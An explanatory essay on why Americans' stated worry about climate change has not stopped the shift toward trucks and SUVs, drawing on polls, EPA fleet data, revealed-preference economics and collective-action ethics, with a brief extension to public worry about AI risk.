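# Why public concern about long-term harms often fails to change behaviour: climate change, vehicle choice and AI risk

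## What people say about climate change and what they drive

Most adults in the United States say they worry about climate change. Yet nearly two thirds of new vehicles built for the US market are pickups and larger or four-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles (SUVs), which on average burn more fuel per mile than the sedans and station wagons they have replaced. This mismatch has become a common example in debates about whether public concern about long-term harms changes what people do and, if it doesn't, what that concern is worth.

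Social scientists keep two kinds of evidence apart here. A stated preference is what people say they want or would do, usually in answer to a survey. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what people choose when they bear the cost. Electric cars give a small example of how the two can come apart. In September 2025 the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) ran a poll with the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Almost twice as many Democrats as Republicans said they were likely to buy an electric vehicle next, according to EPIC's *Americans' Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*, yet the two groups owned them at similar rates. (Only 7% of adults had one in the household, so the comparison is rough.)

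The attitude–behaviour gap is the difference between what a person says matters and what that same person does. Comparing a national poll on climate concern with a national total for truck production cannot establish such a gap, because the people who worry and the people who buy the trucks may be different people.

### Worry, and what people would pay

In March 2026, 44% of U.S. adults worried about global warming "a great deal" and another 22% "a fair amount", according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. A month later, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, put the share who were at least "somewhat worried" at 66%, matching Gallup's combined total. But only 29% of the Yale and George Mason sample chose "very worried", 15 points below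 Gallup's top category, so estimates of how many Americans are deeply worried depend heavily on the wording.

Americans' worry about climate change is high by historical standards. The share who told Gallup they worry "a great deal" was mostly in the low to mid 30s between 2009 and 2016 and has been about 40% or above since 2017, peaking at 46% in 2020. Worry differs sharply by party. The share has averaged 69% among Democrats since 2017, while among Republicans it fell to a new low of 6% in 2026. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) also found a party split in views of harm. In this Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults from March 2026, 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said climate change was harming people in the country a great deal or quite a bit.

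People are also more likely to expect global warming to harm future generations than themselves. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% expected it to do at least a moderate amount of harm to future generations, and 45% expected that much harm to themselves.

Belief that the climate is changing looks steadier than worry, though recent polls disagree. AP-NORC's *Most Americans have been affected by extreme heat this year* (2026) reported in August that 66% of adults thought climate change was happening, down from 73% a year before. The following month, the National Center for Science Education's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population* reported a figure of 74% from the 2026 EPIC and AP-NORC energy survey. The two AP-NORC polls differ by eight points, so it seems unwise to treat either as strong evidence of a trend.

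Willingness to pay is harder to measure than worry, and the wording needs some care. In the September 2025 poll, which covered 3,154 adults, AP-NORC (2025) asked people to suppose that Congress was about to impose a carbon fee to combat climate change. The fee would raise their household's monthly energy costs, including electricity, heating gas and motor fuel, by a stated total. Each respondent saw one amount, which the pollsters drew at random from six between $1 and $100, and said whether they would support the law, oppose it or do neither. At $1 a month, 38% were in favour and 40% against. Support was about 30% at $10 and $20, 24% at $40, 18% at $75 and 22% at $100. (The uptick at the end is probably noise, since only about 500 people saw each price.)

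A hundredfold rise in the price reduced support for the fee by only 16 points, so many respondents were probably judging the law more than what they would pay. It is hard to believe that 40% of adults object to climate policy because of twelve dollars a year. EPIC (2025) put average willingness to pay at about $30 a month, although no price, not even $1, had the support of more than half the sample. A minority would pay a lot, which raises the average above what the typical respondent would pay. As a rough check, if the share in favour at each price is taken as the share willing to pay at least that much, the area under the curve gives an average of about $24 a month for amounts up to $100, and people willing to pay more could account for the rest. The average fell to about $29 in the 2026 poll, which EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) describes as the lowest in a decade after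 adjusting for inflation.

A question in a different format produced a similar pattern. On 20 and 21 April 2026, pollsters for Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters how much they would personally pay each year, in taxes and higher costs, to reduce climate change. About 38% answered "nothing", 15% chose $50 and 16% chose $100. So about seven in ten said they would pay no more than $100 a year, or about $8 a month, while roughly a quarter chose between $250 and $2,500 a year.

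Both questions concern costs that taxes or a law would impose on everyone, so they don't closely match the decision to buy a car. Someone who gives up a large SUV for the climate's sake makes that sacrifice alone. The closest survey evidence on that decision is from the 2025 AP-NORC poll, in which 37% of adults said they were at least somewhat likely to make their next vehicle electric, but only 17% said they were very or extremely likely. Reducing their own impact on the climate was a major reason to buy one for 31%, compared with 39% for saving money on fuel. For 56%, the price of a new electric vehicle was a major reason not to buy one.

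### The vehicles

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new light-duty model since 1975. Its February 2026 report has final figures for model year 2024, when manufacturers produced 14.8 million vehicles for sale in the US (EPA, 2026). Under federal rules, 66% of them counted as trucks, the highest share on record.

That number includes many family vehicles that most people wouldn't call trucks. "Light truck" here means a US regulatory class that covers pickups, vans and most larger or four-wheel-drive SUVs. The class exists because cars and trucks have to meet separate fuel-economy standards. A vehicle can qualify by function, for instance by having an open cargo bed. It can also qualify if it meets off-road requirements such as ground clearance and has either four-wheel drive or a loaded weight rating above 6,000 pounds. One SUV model can therefore be a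 car in its two-wheel-drive version and a truck in its four-wheel-drive version. Of the SUVs produced in 2024 that weighed less than about 3,700 pounds empty, 77% met the truck definition.

The EPA sorts vehicles into five types, two in the car class and three in the truck class. Fuel economy is the EPA's estimate for real-world driving, in miles per gallon (mpg), with electric vehicles' energy use converted to a gasoline equivalent.

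| Vehicle type | Class | Share of production, 1975 | Share of production, 2024 | mpg, 1975 | mpg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan or wagon | Car | 80.6% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 33.5 |
| Car SUV | Car | 0.1% | 10.6% | 11.1 | 39.2 |
| Truck SUV | Truck | 1.7% | 49.6% | 11.0 | 25.7 |
| Minivan or van | Truck | 4.5% | 2.0% | 11.1 | 26.1 |
| Pickup | Truck | 13.1% | 14.1% | 11.9 | 20.5 |

Pickups are the least efficient vehicle type and the only one whose fuel economy has not doubled since 1975. Their engineering has improved, but much of the improvement seems to have gone into size and power. In 1975 the average new pickup weighed slightly less than the average new sedan, but it now weighs about 1,700 pounds more. Its horsepower has risen by 138% over the same period.

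Pickups are not, however, where the market moved. Their share is one point higher than it was in 1975 and well below its peak of 19% in 1994. The big change is the replacement of the sedan by the SUV, and above all by the truck SUV, which alone makes up half of new production. So the figure who usually stars in this argument, the worried citizen at the wheel of a giant pickup, is a poor guide to what changed. (Whether pickup owners need the towing and hauling capacity is a separate matter.)

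Trucks rose from 36% of production in 2012 to more than half in 2018 and 66% in 2024. Gallup's measure of strong worry about climate change rose to its present level over the same years. The increase in worry did not stop the national shift toward trucks, whatever other effects it had.

Yet the average fuel economy of new vehicles reached a record 27.2 mpg in model year 2024, up 41% on 2004 and about double the 13.1 mpg of 1975. Without battery-electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles, the average would be 25.6 mpg. Better technology within each vehicle type has raised average fuel economy more than the shift to less efficient types has lowered it.

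The shift to bigger vehicles still kept fuel use higher than it would have been, and EPA's data allow a rough estimate of how much. If each vehicle type had its 2024 fuel economy but the mix of types were the same as in 2012, the recent low point for trucks, the average would be just under 30 mpg and fuel use per mile would be about 8% lower than it is. By this estimate, the shift has cancelled more than a third of the improvement that buyers would otherwise have seen since 2012. The estimate assumes that each type would be just as efficient in a different market, which isn't certain, but it seems about right, and an effect of that size matters for emissions without reversing the improvement in fuel economy.

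### Three claims that people run together

People who cite these figures often switch between three claims that need different evidence: that Americans do not care about climate change, that they care but do not act, and that they act but not through what they buy.

Surveys suggest that most people care about climate change at least a little, though a sizeable minority, 23%, told Gallup that they do not worry about global warming at all. It is more plausible that worry is widespread but shallow than that most people do not care. In the Yale and George Mason survey, fewer than a third of adults are "very worried", and 69% rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends. Talking about it takes almost no money or effort, so the expense or difficulty of acting cannot explain why most people rarely discuss it.

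Showing that people care about climate change but do not act on it requires knowing both how worried each person is and what that person drives. In a town where the worried half drive small sedans and the unworried half drive pickups, a poll would find widespread worry and a traffic count would find many trucks, yet nobody would be behaving inconsistently. The national figures are compatible both with that town and with one where every pickup owner is very worried about the climate.

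People who worry about climate change may act in ways other than shopping, since many Americans do not see it as a problem for shoppers to solve. Kennedy and Pula found that, among adults who see at least some harm from climate change, most thought the federal government and large companies could make a big difference, and far fewer thought ordinary people could. EPIC reports that the share who assign individuals a great deal or a lot of responsibility for addressing climate change fell from 50% in 2019 to 31% in 2025, while 60% said the same of the federal government. Someone who thinks the responsibility lies mainly with government might buy an SUV, vote for stricter rules on SUVs and see no conflict. In the 2026 poll, most people were unwilling to pay a monthly carbon fee, but 62% wanted companies to pay a carbon tax. Some people do also act through their purchases. In the Yale and George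 Mason sample, 29% said they had bought from a company in the past year to reward its climate efforts, and 26% said they had avoided one to punish it. These figures are self-reported, though, and a single purchase was enough to count.

### The comparison with AI, and four explanations

Commentators now extend the argument to artificial intelligence (AI). Worry about AI is also common, with 44% of adults telling AP-NORC in 2025 that it would do more to hurt than to help society over the next decade. Some of the harms people fear, such as lost jobs or lost human influence, would also build up over years rather than arrive in a single disaster. Commentators argue that if Americans bought bigger vehicles despite decades of worry about the climate, worry about AI may change behaviour just as little. How far that follows depends on why concern about the climate hasn't changed what people drive.

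There are four main explanations for the gap between what people say about climate change and what they drive. The first is that purchases show what people really want, while survey answers commit them to nothing. The second is that one buyer's choice has almost no effect on the climate, so a worried person can reasonably buy a truck and still want a rule that binds everyone. The third is that buyers weigh a harm decades away against comfort and a monthly payment, which are both immediate. The fourth is that the gap is mainly due to prices, regulations and carmakers, which together determine much of what is for sale before buyers make a choice.

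## The view that purchases show what people really want

The idea that purchases show what people really want comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy at given prices and incomes, so that economists would not have to guess how much satisfaction buyers get. If a shopper picks one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the chosen basket is, in Samuelson's later phrase, "revealed preferred" to the other.

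The method works only if the shopper's choices are consistent. Suppose a person buys basket *x* when a different basket *y* would have cost no more. If the same person later buys *y*, consistency requires that *x* cost more than *y* at the new prices. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who buys an SUV when a sedan costs no more, and next time buys the sedan when the SUV costs no more, violates the axiom unless their tastes or needs have changed. If a person's purchases satisfy this axiom, and a stricter condition that rules out circular rankings among three or more baskets, an economist can use those purchases to rank the baskets by preference and predict later choices.

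People who apply the idea to climate change go further than Samuelson did. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The buyer of a large SUV or pickup could have bought a more efficient car.
2. The buyer knew that the two would burn different amounts of fuel.
3. The buyer ranked the options, counting everything they cared about, and took the best one.
4. So whatever the buyer tells a pollster, their worry about the climate is weak.

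This view is appealing because telling a pollster that you are worried takes a few seconds and costs nothing, whereas a new vehicle is one of the largest purchases most households make.

*Great News! Americans Don't Really Care About Climate Change*, a 2015 article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, made this case by comparing what Americans said about climate change with how they drove. Roughly 75% called it a problem that needed fixing, but fewer than 3% of cars and light trucks ran on anything other than gasoline or diesel, and the share of commuters who drove to work alone had risen from 64% in 1980 to 74%. The article concluded that, whatever people say, "they don't act like they care one bit," though it allowed that solo commuting might have risen for other reasons, such as workplaces spreading out.

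Marc Andreessen made the same argument about AI in January 2026 on The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026). He said that there are two ways to understand people, asking them and watching them, and that the answers often differ. American voters sound panicked about AI in polls, he said, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI." a16z's page for the episode, *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), identifies him as a co-founder and general partner of the investment firm, and he said on the show that the firm was "aggressively investing" behind every AI strategy with a plausible chance of working. He gains financially if people keep using AI and if politicians discount the polls, which is a good reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

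### How much people overstate what they would pay

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments on hypothetical bias, the amount by which people overstate what they would pay or do when nothing is at stake. Researchers typically ask one group what they would pay for something and have another group pay for it with real money. The results vary a lot by product. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, reports that people in early studies consistently overstated what they would pay for hunting permits but were about right for pints of strawberries.

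List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 of these studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy and colleagues included only studies that used the same method to measure hypothetical and real willingness to pay, in money. Across those 28 studies, stated payments averaged 2.6 times real ones, but the median ratio was only 1.35. A few extreme results explain most of the gap between the mean and the median (in the largest, people said they would pay 25 times what others paid). Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, found the same pattern in 87 studies, with a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. The popular claim that people say double or triple what they would pay is therefore about right for the average,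 but in a typical comparison they overstate by about 40%.

*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covers a larger set of about 130 studies. Overall, people said they would pay almost twice what they actually paid, according to an Ohio State University news release, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (Crane, 2018). Hu thought the true gap might be even larger, because people who spend real money in an experiment sometimes know they are being watched.

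I would also expect more bias for something as expensive as a car, because Murphy and colleagues found that the overstatement grows with the sum. Their simplest model predicts that people who say they would pay about $7 will pay about $4, and that people who say about $27 will pay about $10. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average bias of only 21%, but it was larger for higher-valued products. The largest stated sum in Murphy and colleagues' data was about $300, so these experiments can't establish a ratio for new vehicles. Still, I would discount "I'm likely to buy an electric car next" by more than the typical 40%.

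However, the bias is much smaller when people think their answers matter. In Crane's account of the Penn and Hu results, stressing the importance of honest answers reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. Asking people how certain they were reduced it by 99%, and warning them that people tend to overstate what they would pay reduced it by 41%. This suggests that much of the bias comes from how researchers ask, and that people can often report what they would pay if they have a reason to take the question seriously.

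Hypothetical bias is a good reason to mark down what people say they would pay, but not to conclude that they would pay nothing. EPIC's 2025 estimate of average willingness to pay for climate policy was about $30 a month. Dividing that by the ratios above gives about $21 (using 1.4) or $10 (using List and Gallet's factor of 3). These figures are rough, because a monthly fee that a law imposes on everyone differs from most of the goods in the experiments. Across roughly 130 million American households, $10 a month would still come to about $16 billion a year. The ratios also can't be applied to survey answers about worry, which don't involve a payment.

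### Asking believers in AI catastrophe for their bets

Some economists put a sharper version of this argument to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University has asked whether they are "short the market", meaning whether they have bet that asset prices will fall. Someone who is confident of disaster within ten years should be able to profit from that belief, because most investors don't share it. If they keep their savings in an ordinary retirement fund, perhaps they don't quite believe it.

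Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied a similar test to investors as a whole in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) Their argument rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. In simplified form it is:

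r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the annual chance that everyone dies, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone much richer soon (high g), because they will have plenty anyway, or if they expect it to kill everyone soon (high δ), because they won't live to spend the money. In both cases they save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up.

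The effects could be large. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the rate is 3%, and a 10% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 13%. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded less than 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect either outcome soon, and that anyone who disagreed could bet on rising rates, for instance by selling long-term bonds short. (That was a reading of early 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since.)

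The main reply is that it's hard to profit from correctly predicting the end of the world. A short seller who is right about extinction makes money only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend it. A believer could instead borrow heavily and enjoy the money now, which works even if nobody else ever agrees. But few households can borrow much at close to the government's rate, and people who think they can help prevent a catastrophe may have better uses for their savings.

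The test also works poorly for people with moderate views. A 10% chance of extinction spread over 30 years adds only about a third of a percentage point to the annual interest rate, which would be very hard to separate from everything else that moves bond yields. The test works even less well for slow-moving AI risk, such as a gradual loss of jobs or human influence. Someone who expects AI to push wages down and profits up might sensibly buy shares in AI companies as insurance, and their portfolio would look like an optimist's. I think Cowen's question is fair for people who are confident of doom within a few years, but they are a small part of the public that worries about AI.

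### What a choice can reveal

A choice shows what someone prefers only if the observer knows what that person believed. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), described a sensible person whose choices look inconsistent. This person stays when an acquaintance offers tea, but leaves when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Their taste for tea hasn't changed, but they have learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

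Beliefs matter just as much when someone buys a truck. A person who cares a great deal about the climate but believes that one vehicle makes no difference to it may buy the same SUV as a person who doesn't care at all. The Federalist partly concedes this when it includes, among possible reasons for Americans' behaviour, a recognition that "there is really nothing we can do about it", which a very worried person could also believe.

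The premise that buyers know the difference in fuel use is fairly safe for most vehicles, since new cars in the US carry a label with their fuel economy and estimated fuel costs. It is weaker for the biggest pickups. According to Bloomberg's *The Dangerous Rise of the Supersized Pickup Truck* (2021), heavy-duty models such as the Ford F-250 and Ram 2500 had no EPA fuel-economy rating because regulators treat them as work machines.

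People can also know the facts and still choose in ways that they would not defend on reflection. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian listed five conditions that make choices a poor guide to what people want:

- people accept a default without really deciding;
- the choice is complex;
- they have little experience of making it;
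- sellers' marketing steers them;
- the costs and benefits fall at different times.

Vehicle purchases do fairly well on the first of these, since people don't get a vehicle by default and most buyers give the decision some thought. They do worse on the others. Most households buy a vehicle only once every several years, carmakers advertise heavily, and the fuel bills arrive long after the buyer has chosen. A vehicle purchase seems to me a middling guide to what people want, better than a pension plan their employer chose for them but worse than their weekly groceries.

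The weakest step, though, is the last one, which infers from the purchase that the buyer's worry is weak. A purchase shows which option the buyer ranked higher, but it doesn't measure how strongly they care about the climate. Someone who buys an SUV has shown only that they valued its advantages more than whatever climate benefit they saw in the sedan, and the full benefit of one sedan is modest.

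A rough calculation shows how modest. At the EPA's average fuel economy for each type, a 2024 truck SUV would burn about 1,600 gallons more than a sedan over 180,000 miles. If both run on gasoline, that means about 14 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the EPA put the worldwide damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at about $190, which makes the extra harm a little under $3,000 over the vehicle's life. Now imagine a buyer who treats all of that harm, to everyone on Earth, as a bill they have to pay personally. That buyer would still choose the SUV if its room and comfort were worth more than $3,000 to them, after allowing for its higher price and fuel costs. Plenty of families would probably say that they are. So the purchase can't tell us whether the buyer is indifferent to the climate or unusually conscientious about it. (A much higher estimate of the damage would change the sum, but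 few people who worry about the climate have any particular figure in mind.)

Andreessen's argument has a similar problem. When people use a chatbot, they reveal that it is worth the price to them, and for a free version the price is mostly their time. They don't reveal whether they would like AI to develop more slowly, because nobody sells that option. A copywriter who thinks AI is ruining the trade may use it every day because competitors do. (Whether everyone is in fact using AI is a separate question.)

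### What pickup buyers are paying for

A truck also combines many features that the buyer cannot separate. Most of what the public knows about how owners use their pickups comes from Strategic Vision, a research firm that surveys about 250,000 vehicle buyers a year. Articles often cite its figures as proof that owners don't need their trucks, but the figures look quite different across articles such as a 2019 piece on the car website The Drive, the Los Angeles Times' *Ford's new F-150* (2020), Axios' *How pickup trucks became so imposing* (2023), and Carscoops' *Everyone's Buying Pickup Trucks, But Almost No One's Using Them That Way* (2025).

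| Report | Owners | Towing | Hauling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Drive | All trucks | 75% once a year or less | 35% once a year or less |
| Los Angeles Times | All trucks | At least 50% at least once a year | More than 80% at least once a year |
| Axios | All pickups | Two thirds rarely or never | A third rarely or never |
| Carscoops | Full-size pickups | 32% never | 61% at least once a month |

Much of the disagreement comes from where each writer set the cutoff. An owner who tows a boat to the lake every June tows both "once a year or less" and "at least once a year". If the first two rows described the same owners, at least a quarter of them would tow exactly once a year, and a writer could put them in either group. "Rarely" is even less precise. PowerNation's *Study Claims That Most Pickup Truck Owners Don’t Actually Use Them For Truck Stuff* reports that 7% of Ford F-150 owners towed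 frequently, 29% occasionally and 63% rarely or never. Combined with the finding that 32% of full-size pickup owners never tow, this suggests that about a third never tow, about a third tow rarely, and the rest tow at least occasionally. These shares are approximate because the figures cover different years and models.

Only about one in ten truck owners never tow or haul anything. A widely repeated figure of 90% is easy to misread as the share who never tow, because a table in the Carscoops article describes it as the share of trucks "never used for business, towing, or worksites". According to the article's text, the figure covers only work uses, and nearly nine in ten owners never tow for a business or do their job out of the truck.

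Most pickup owners haul something at least once a month. The share ranges from 58% for standard pickups, such as the Toyota Tacoma, to 74% for heavy-duty ones, according to Carscoops' *New Study Shatters The 'Pavement Princess' Myth About EV Truck Owners*. Heavy towing is much less common, and only about 8% of full-size owners do it weekly. Many owners could presumably manage with a smaller vehicle and rent a truck a few times a year, but it's an exaggeration to say they have no use for the one they own.

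Pickup buyers are paying for other things too. In 2020, 85% of the pickups sold had a second row of seats, according to Bloomberg, so many of them serve as family cars. Image also matters. When Strategic Vision asked owners which traits they associated with their vehicle, F-150 owners stood out for choosing "powerful" and "rugged", Axios reported. Alexander Edwards, the firm's president, told Carscoops that owners want the truck to help them "become their ideal self". He had also told the Los Angeles Times in 2020 that most truck people buy one "because there's a reason for it", and the same person could easily have both motives.

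This makes it hard to tell from a purchase whether the buyer cares about the climate. The ideal test would be a choice between two trucks that differed only in fuel use. The hybrid F-150 that the Los Angeles Times reviewed comes close, since for as little as $1,900 extra a buyer could get much the same truck with better mileage. But the hybrid was also powerful, at 430 horsepower, and could run power tools from the tailgate. A buyer who doesn't care about the climate might well pay for those features, and one who does care might not have the $1,900.

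The buyers who spoke to Bloomberg show how little a purchase reveals without the reasons for it. Jeff Weidner, an assistant professor in El Paso, Texas, wanted room for six people on long trips and planned to buy a mid-size Toyota Tacoma. The dealer had hardly any in stock and pushed the full-size Tundra. Weidner bought one and likes it, but feels a little guilty about it. Michael Powell, a social worker in rural Maine, would prefer a compact car but drives a truck because everyone else in town does. He has post-traumatic stress disorder from a crash and feels in danger on the road in anything smaller. Under Samuelson's method, we would conclude that Powell prefers a truck, which is correct on the roads as they are. But we wouldn't learn from his purchase that he might happily switch to a compact if his neighbours did too.

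## The view that one purchase changes too little to matter

Someone who worries about the climate but buys a truck anyway may be facing a collective action problem, in which everyone benefits if everyone acts, but each person does better by leaving it to others. On this view, the worry is real but doesn't change what the person buys because a single purchase achieves so little.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest won't necessarily work together to further it, the way one person pursues their own. Many social scientists had assumed they would. But when a group gets what it wants, it usually can't keep the benefit from members who did nothing to help. Economists use the term "free rider" for someone who takes such a benefit without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's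 *The Free Rider Problem* introduces the idea with drivers who could each pay a bit extra for a cleaner car.

Suppose a contribution costs one member C and is worth V to the whole group, and that this member receives a fraction F of the benefit. The member's own gain is

A = F × V − C

so contributing pays only if F is larger than C/V. If three neighbours share a driveway and a $100 repair is worth $600 to them in total, each gets $200 of benefit, and any one of them would gain by paying for the whole job. If a thousand households share the same $600 of benefit, each gets 60 cents and nobody pays. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or a separate reward for those who contribute, even when every member agrees on the goal.

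Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is too strong, because people in laboratory games typically put about half their stake into a common pot in the first round, though they give less in later rounds. But those stakes are usually a few dollars, and giving up the vehicle you want is a much bigger sacrifice.

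### One pickup

According to the EPA, the average new pickup gets 20.3 mpg and the average new sedan or wagon gets 31.7, excluding plug-in vehicles. At 12,000 miles a year, the pickup burns about 213 more gallons and emits about 1.9 more tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 15 years the difference comes to 28 tonnes, roughly twice the gap between a truck SUV and a sedan.

At $190 a tonne, the extra emissions do about $5,400 of harm to the world. If that harm were divided equally among 8.2 billion people, the buyer's share would be less than a millionth of a dollar. Climate damage doesn't fall equally, but a buyer who suffered a thousand times the average would still lose less than a tenth of a cent.

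Most people also care about others to some degree. Suppose the pickup is worth $1,000 more to the buyer than the sedan, after accounting for its price and its extra fuel, which costs about $9,600 over the 15 years at $3 a gallon. The choice then depends on how much weight the buyer gives to a dollar of harm to a stranger.

| A dollar of harm to a stranger counts as | Climate cost the buyer counts | Choice |
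|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under a millionth of a dollar | Pickup |
| 1 cent | $54 | Pickup |
| 10 cents | $540 | Pickup |
| 19 cents | About $1,000 | Roughly even |
| 1 dollar | $5,400 | Sedan |

A buyer who gave the interests of every stranger on Earth a tenth of the weight of their own would be unusually generous, but would still choose the pickup. So a buyer can care about the climate, know the numbers and buy the pickup without being inconsistent.

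### Where the $190 comes from

The $190 is an estimate of the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. In EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), analysts projected population, income and emissions, and modelled the warming from an extra tonne. They then estimated the damage in three ways, averaged the results and discounted future losses to a present value, using a rate that starts at about 2% a year for the $190 figure. The analysts thought their estimates were probably too low because the models leave out many kinds of damage.

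The figure no longer has any official standing in the US government. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group responsible for the government's shared estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). That May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, by the White House's acting regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark (2025), told agencies not to put a dollar value on the harm from emissions, even when they measure them, saying the uncertainties are too great. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure. The uncertainties are real, but leaving the harm out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is a poor estimate.

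Estimates of the harm from the pickup's extra emissions vary widely. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the EPA used $1 to $8 a tonne, counting only harm within the United States and discounting the future more steeply. At those values the extra emissions do between $28 and about $230 of harm. The 2023 range for emissions in 2030, $140 to $380 a tonne, gives roughly $4,000 to $10,800. The difference matters a great deal to a conscientious buyer, but not to one who cares only about the harm that falls on them, which is around a millionth of a dollar at most.

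### Driving a gas-guzzler for fun

Olson also made the stronger claim that even a wholly unselfish person would have no reason to contribute if nobody could perceive the effect. He compared someone who contributed anyway to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. If he is right, the last row of the table is wrong, and even a wholly unselfish buyer would have no reason to avoid the pickup.

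The best-known defence of a similar claim about the climate is by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*. His example is someone who takes a gas-guzzler out on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He doesn't dispute that people are changing the climate or that governments ought to act. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The drive is wrong only if it breaks some defensible moral principle.
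2. A principle against causing harm doesn't cover it. An ordinary act causes a harm only if it is necessary or sufficient for that harm, and one drive is neither.
3. A principle against making things worse, or against raising risks, doesn't cover it either, because climate change would be just as bad without the drive.
4. Principles that don't depend on harm, such as those about virtue or about what would happen if everyone did the same, also fail.
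5. So nobody can claim to know that the drive is wrong.

The Blog of the APA's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016) illustrates the second premise with a person injured in a flood 35 years in the future. Nobody can show that one particular driver could have prevented the flood by staying at home, and that driver's emissions alone could not have caused it.

*It's Not My Fault* qualifies its conclusion by allowing that it may be morally better not to waste gas, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed. Sinnott-Armstrong would rather people enjoyed their Sunday drives while campaigning to make them illegal.

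Several philosophers reply that an act should be judged by its expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), John Nolt denies the third premise. He assigned each emitter a share of the people whom climate change will seriously harm over the coming centuries, in proportion to their emissions, and estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions will seriously harm or kill one or two people. The pickup's extra 28 tonnes are about 2% of those emissions, which suggests a 2 to 4% chance of seriously harming someone. But this figure is based on the average harm per tonne, and the harm from one additional tonne could be different.

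John Broome also denies this premise in *Climate Matters* (2012), and regards emitting as an injustice to the people it harms. He estimated that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country, about 800 tonnes, will destroy more than six months of healthy human life. At that rate, the pickup's extra emissions would destroy about a week. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), R. Daniel Bressler estimates that each additional 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 causes one extra death by 2100, which gives the pickup's extra emissions about a 1 in 160 chance of causing a death. These estimates differ widely, so it would be unwise to rely on any of them, but none is close to zero.

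In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan disputes the second premise, or at least our confidence in it. His main example is a shopper buying a chicken. If the butcher orders 25 chickens at a time, 24 purchases in 25 change nothing, but the twenty-fifth triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know whether theirs is the twenty-fifth purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing that order, so on average each purchase adds one chicken. Likewise, a driver can't rule out that some particular harm would not happen without their emissions.

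Mark Budolfson rejects both Broome's and Sinnott-Armstrong's positions, and defends the familiar idea that nobody is required to do something both burdensome and futile. He has also argued that supply chains contain waste and slack, so a shopper's chance of triggering an order may be much lower than Kagan's arithmetic implies. This is a good point about chickens but a weaker one about carbon dioxide, because warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative emissions, with no known slack to absorb a small addition. By climate scientists' central estimate, 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about a hundred-billionth of a degree. Nobody will notice this warming, but it applies to everyone for centuries.

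Markets can still offset part of what a driver saves. If one person burns less fuel, the price falls very slightly and others burn a little more. When binding standards limited a carmaker's average emissions, selling an additional efficient car could also let it sell another truck. The EPA eliminated its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, so choosing a sedan may now do more good than before.

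The third premise therefore looks false. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that a ban on every act that raises risk would forbid almost everything, but we can weigh an act's expected harm against its benefits without banning it. At $190 a tonne of carbon dioxide, a 25-mile drive in the average pickup does about $2 of harm. That is a good reason to skip the drive only if you barely want to take it. But buying the pickup commits the owner to thousands of such trips. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) are right that an argument for cutting emissions should rest on this harm, since it is why anyone wants emissions cut.

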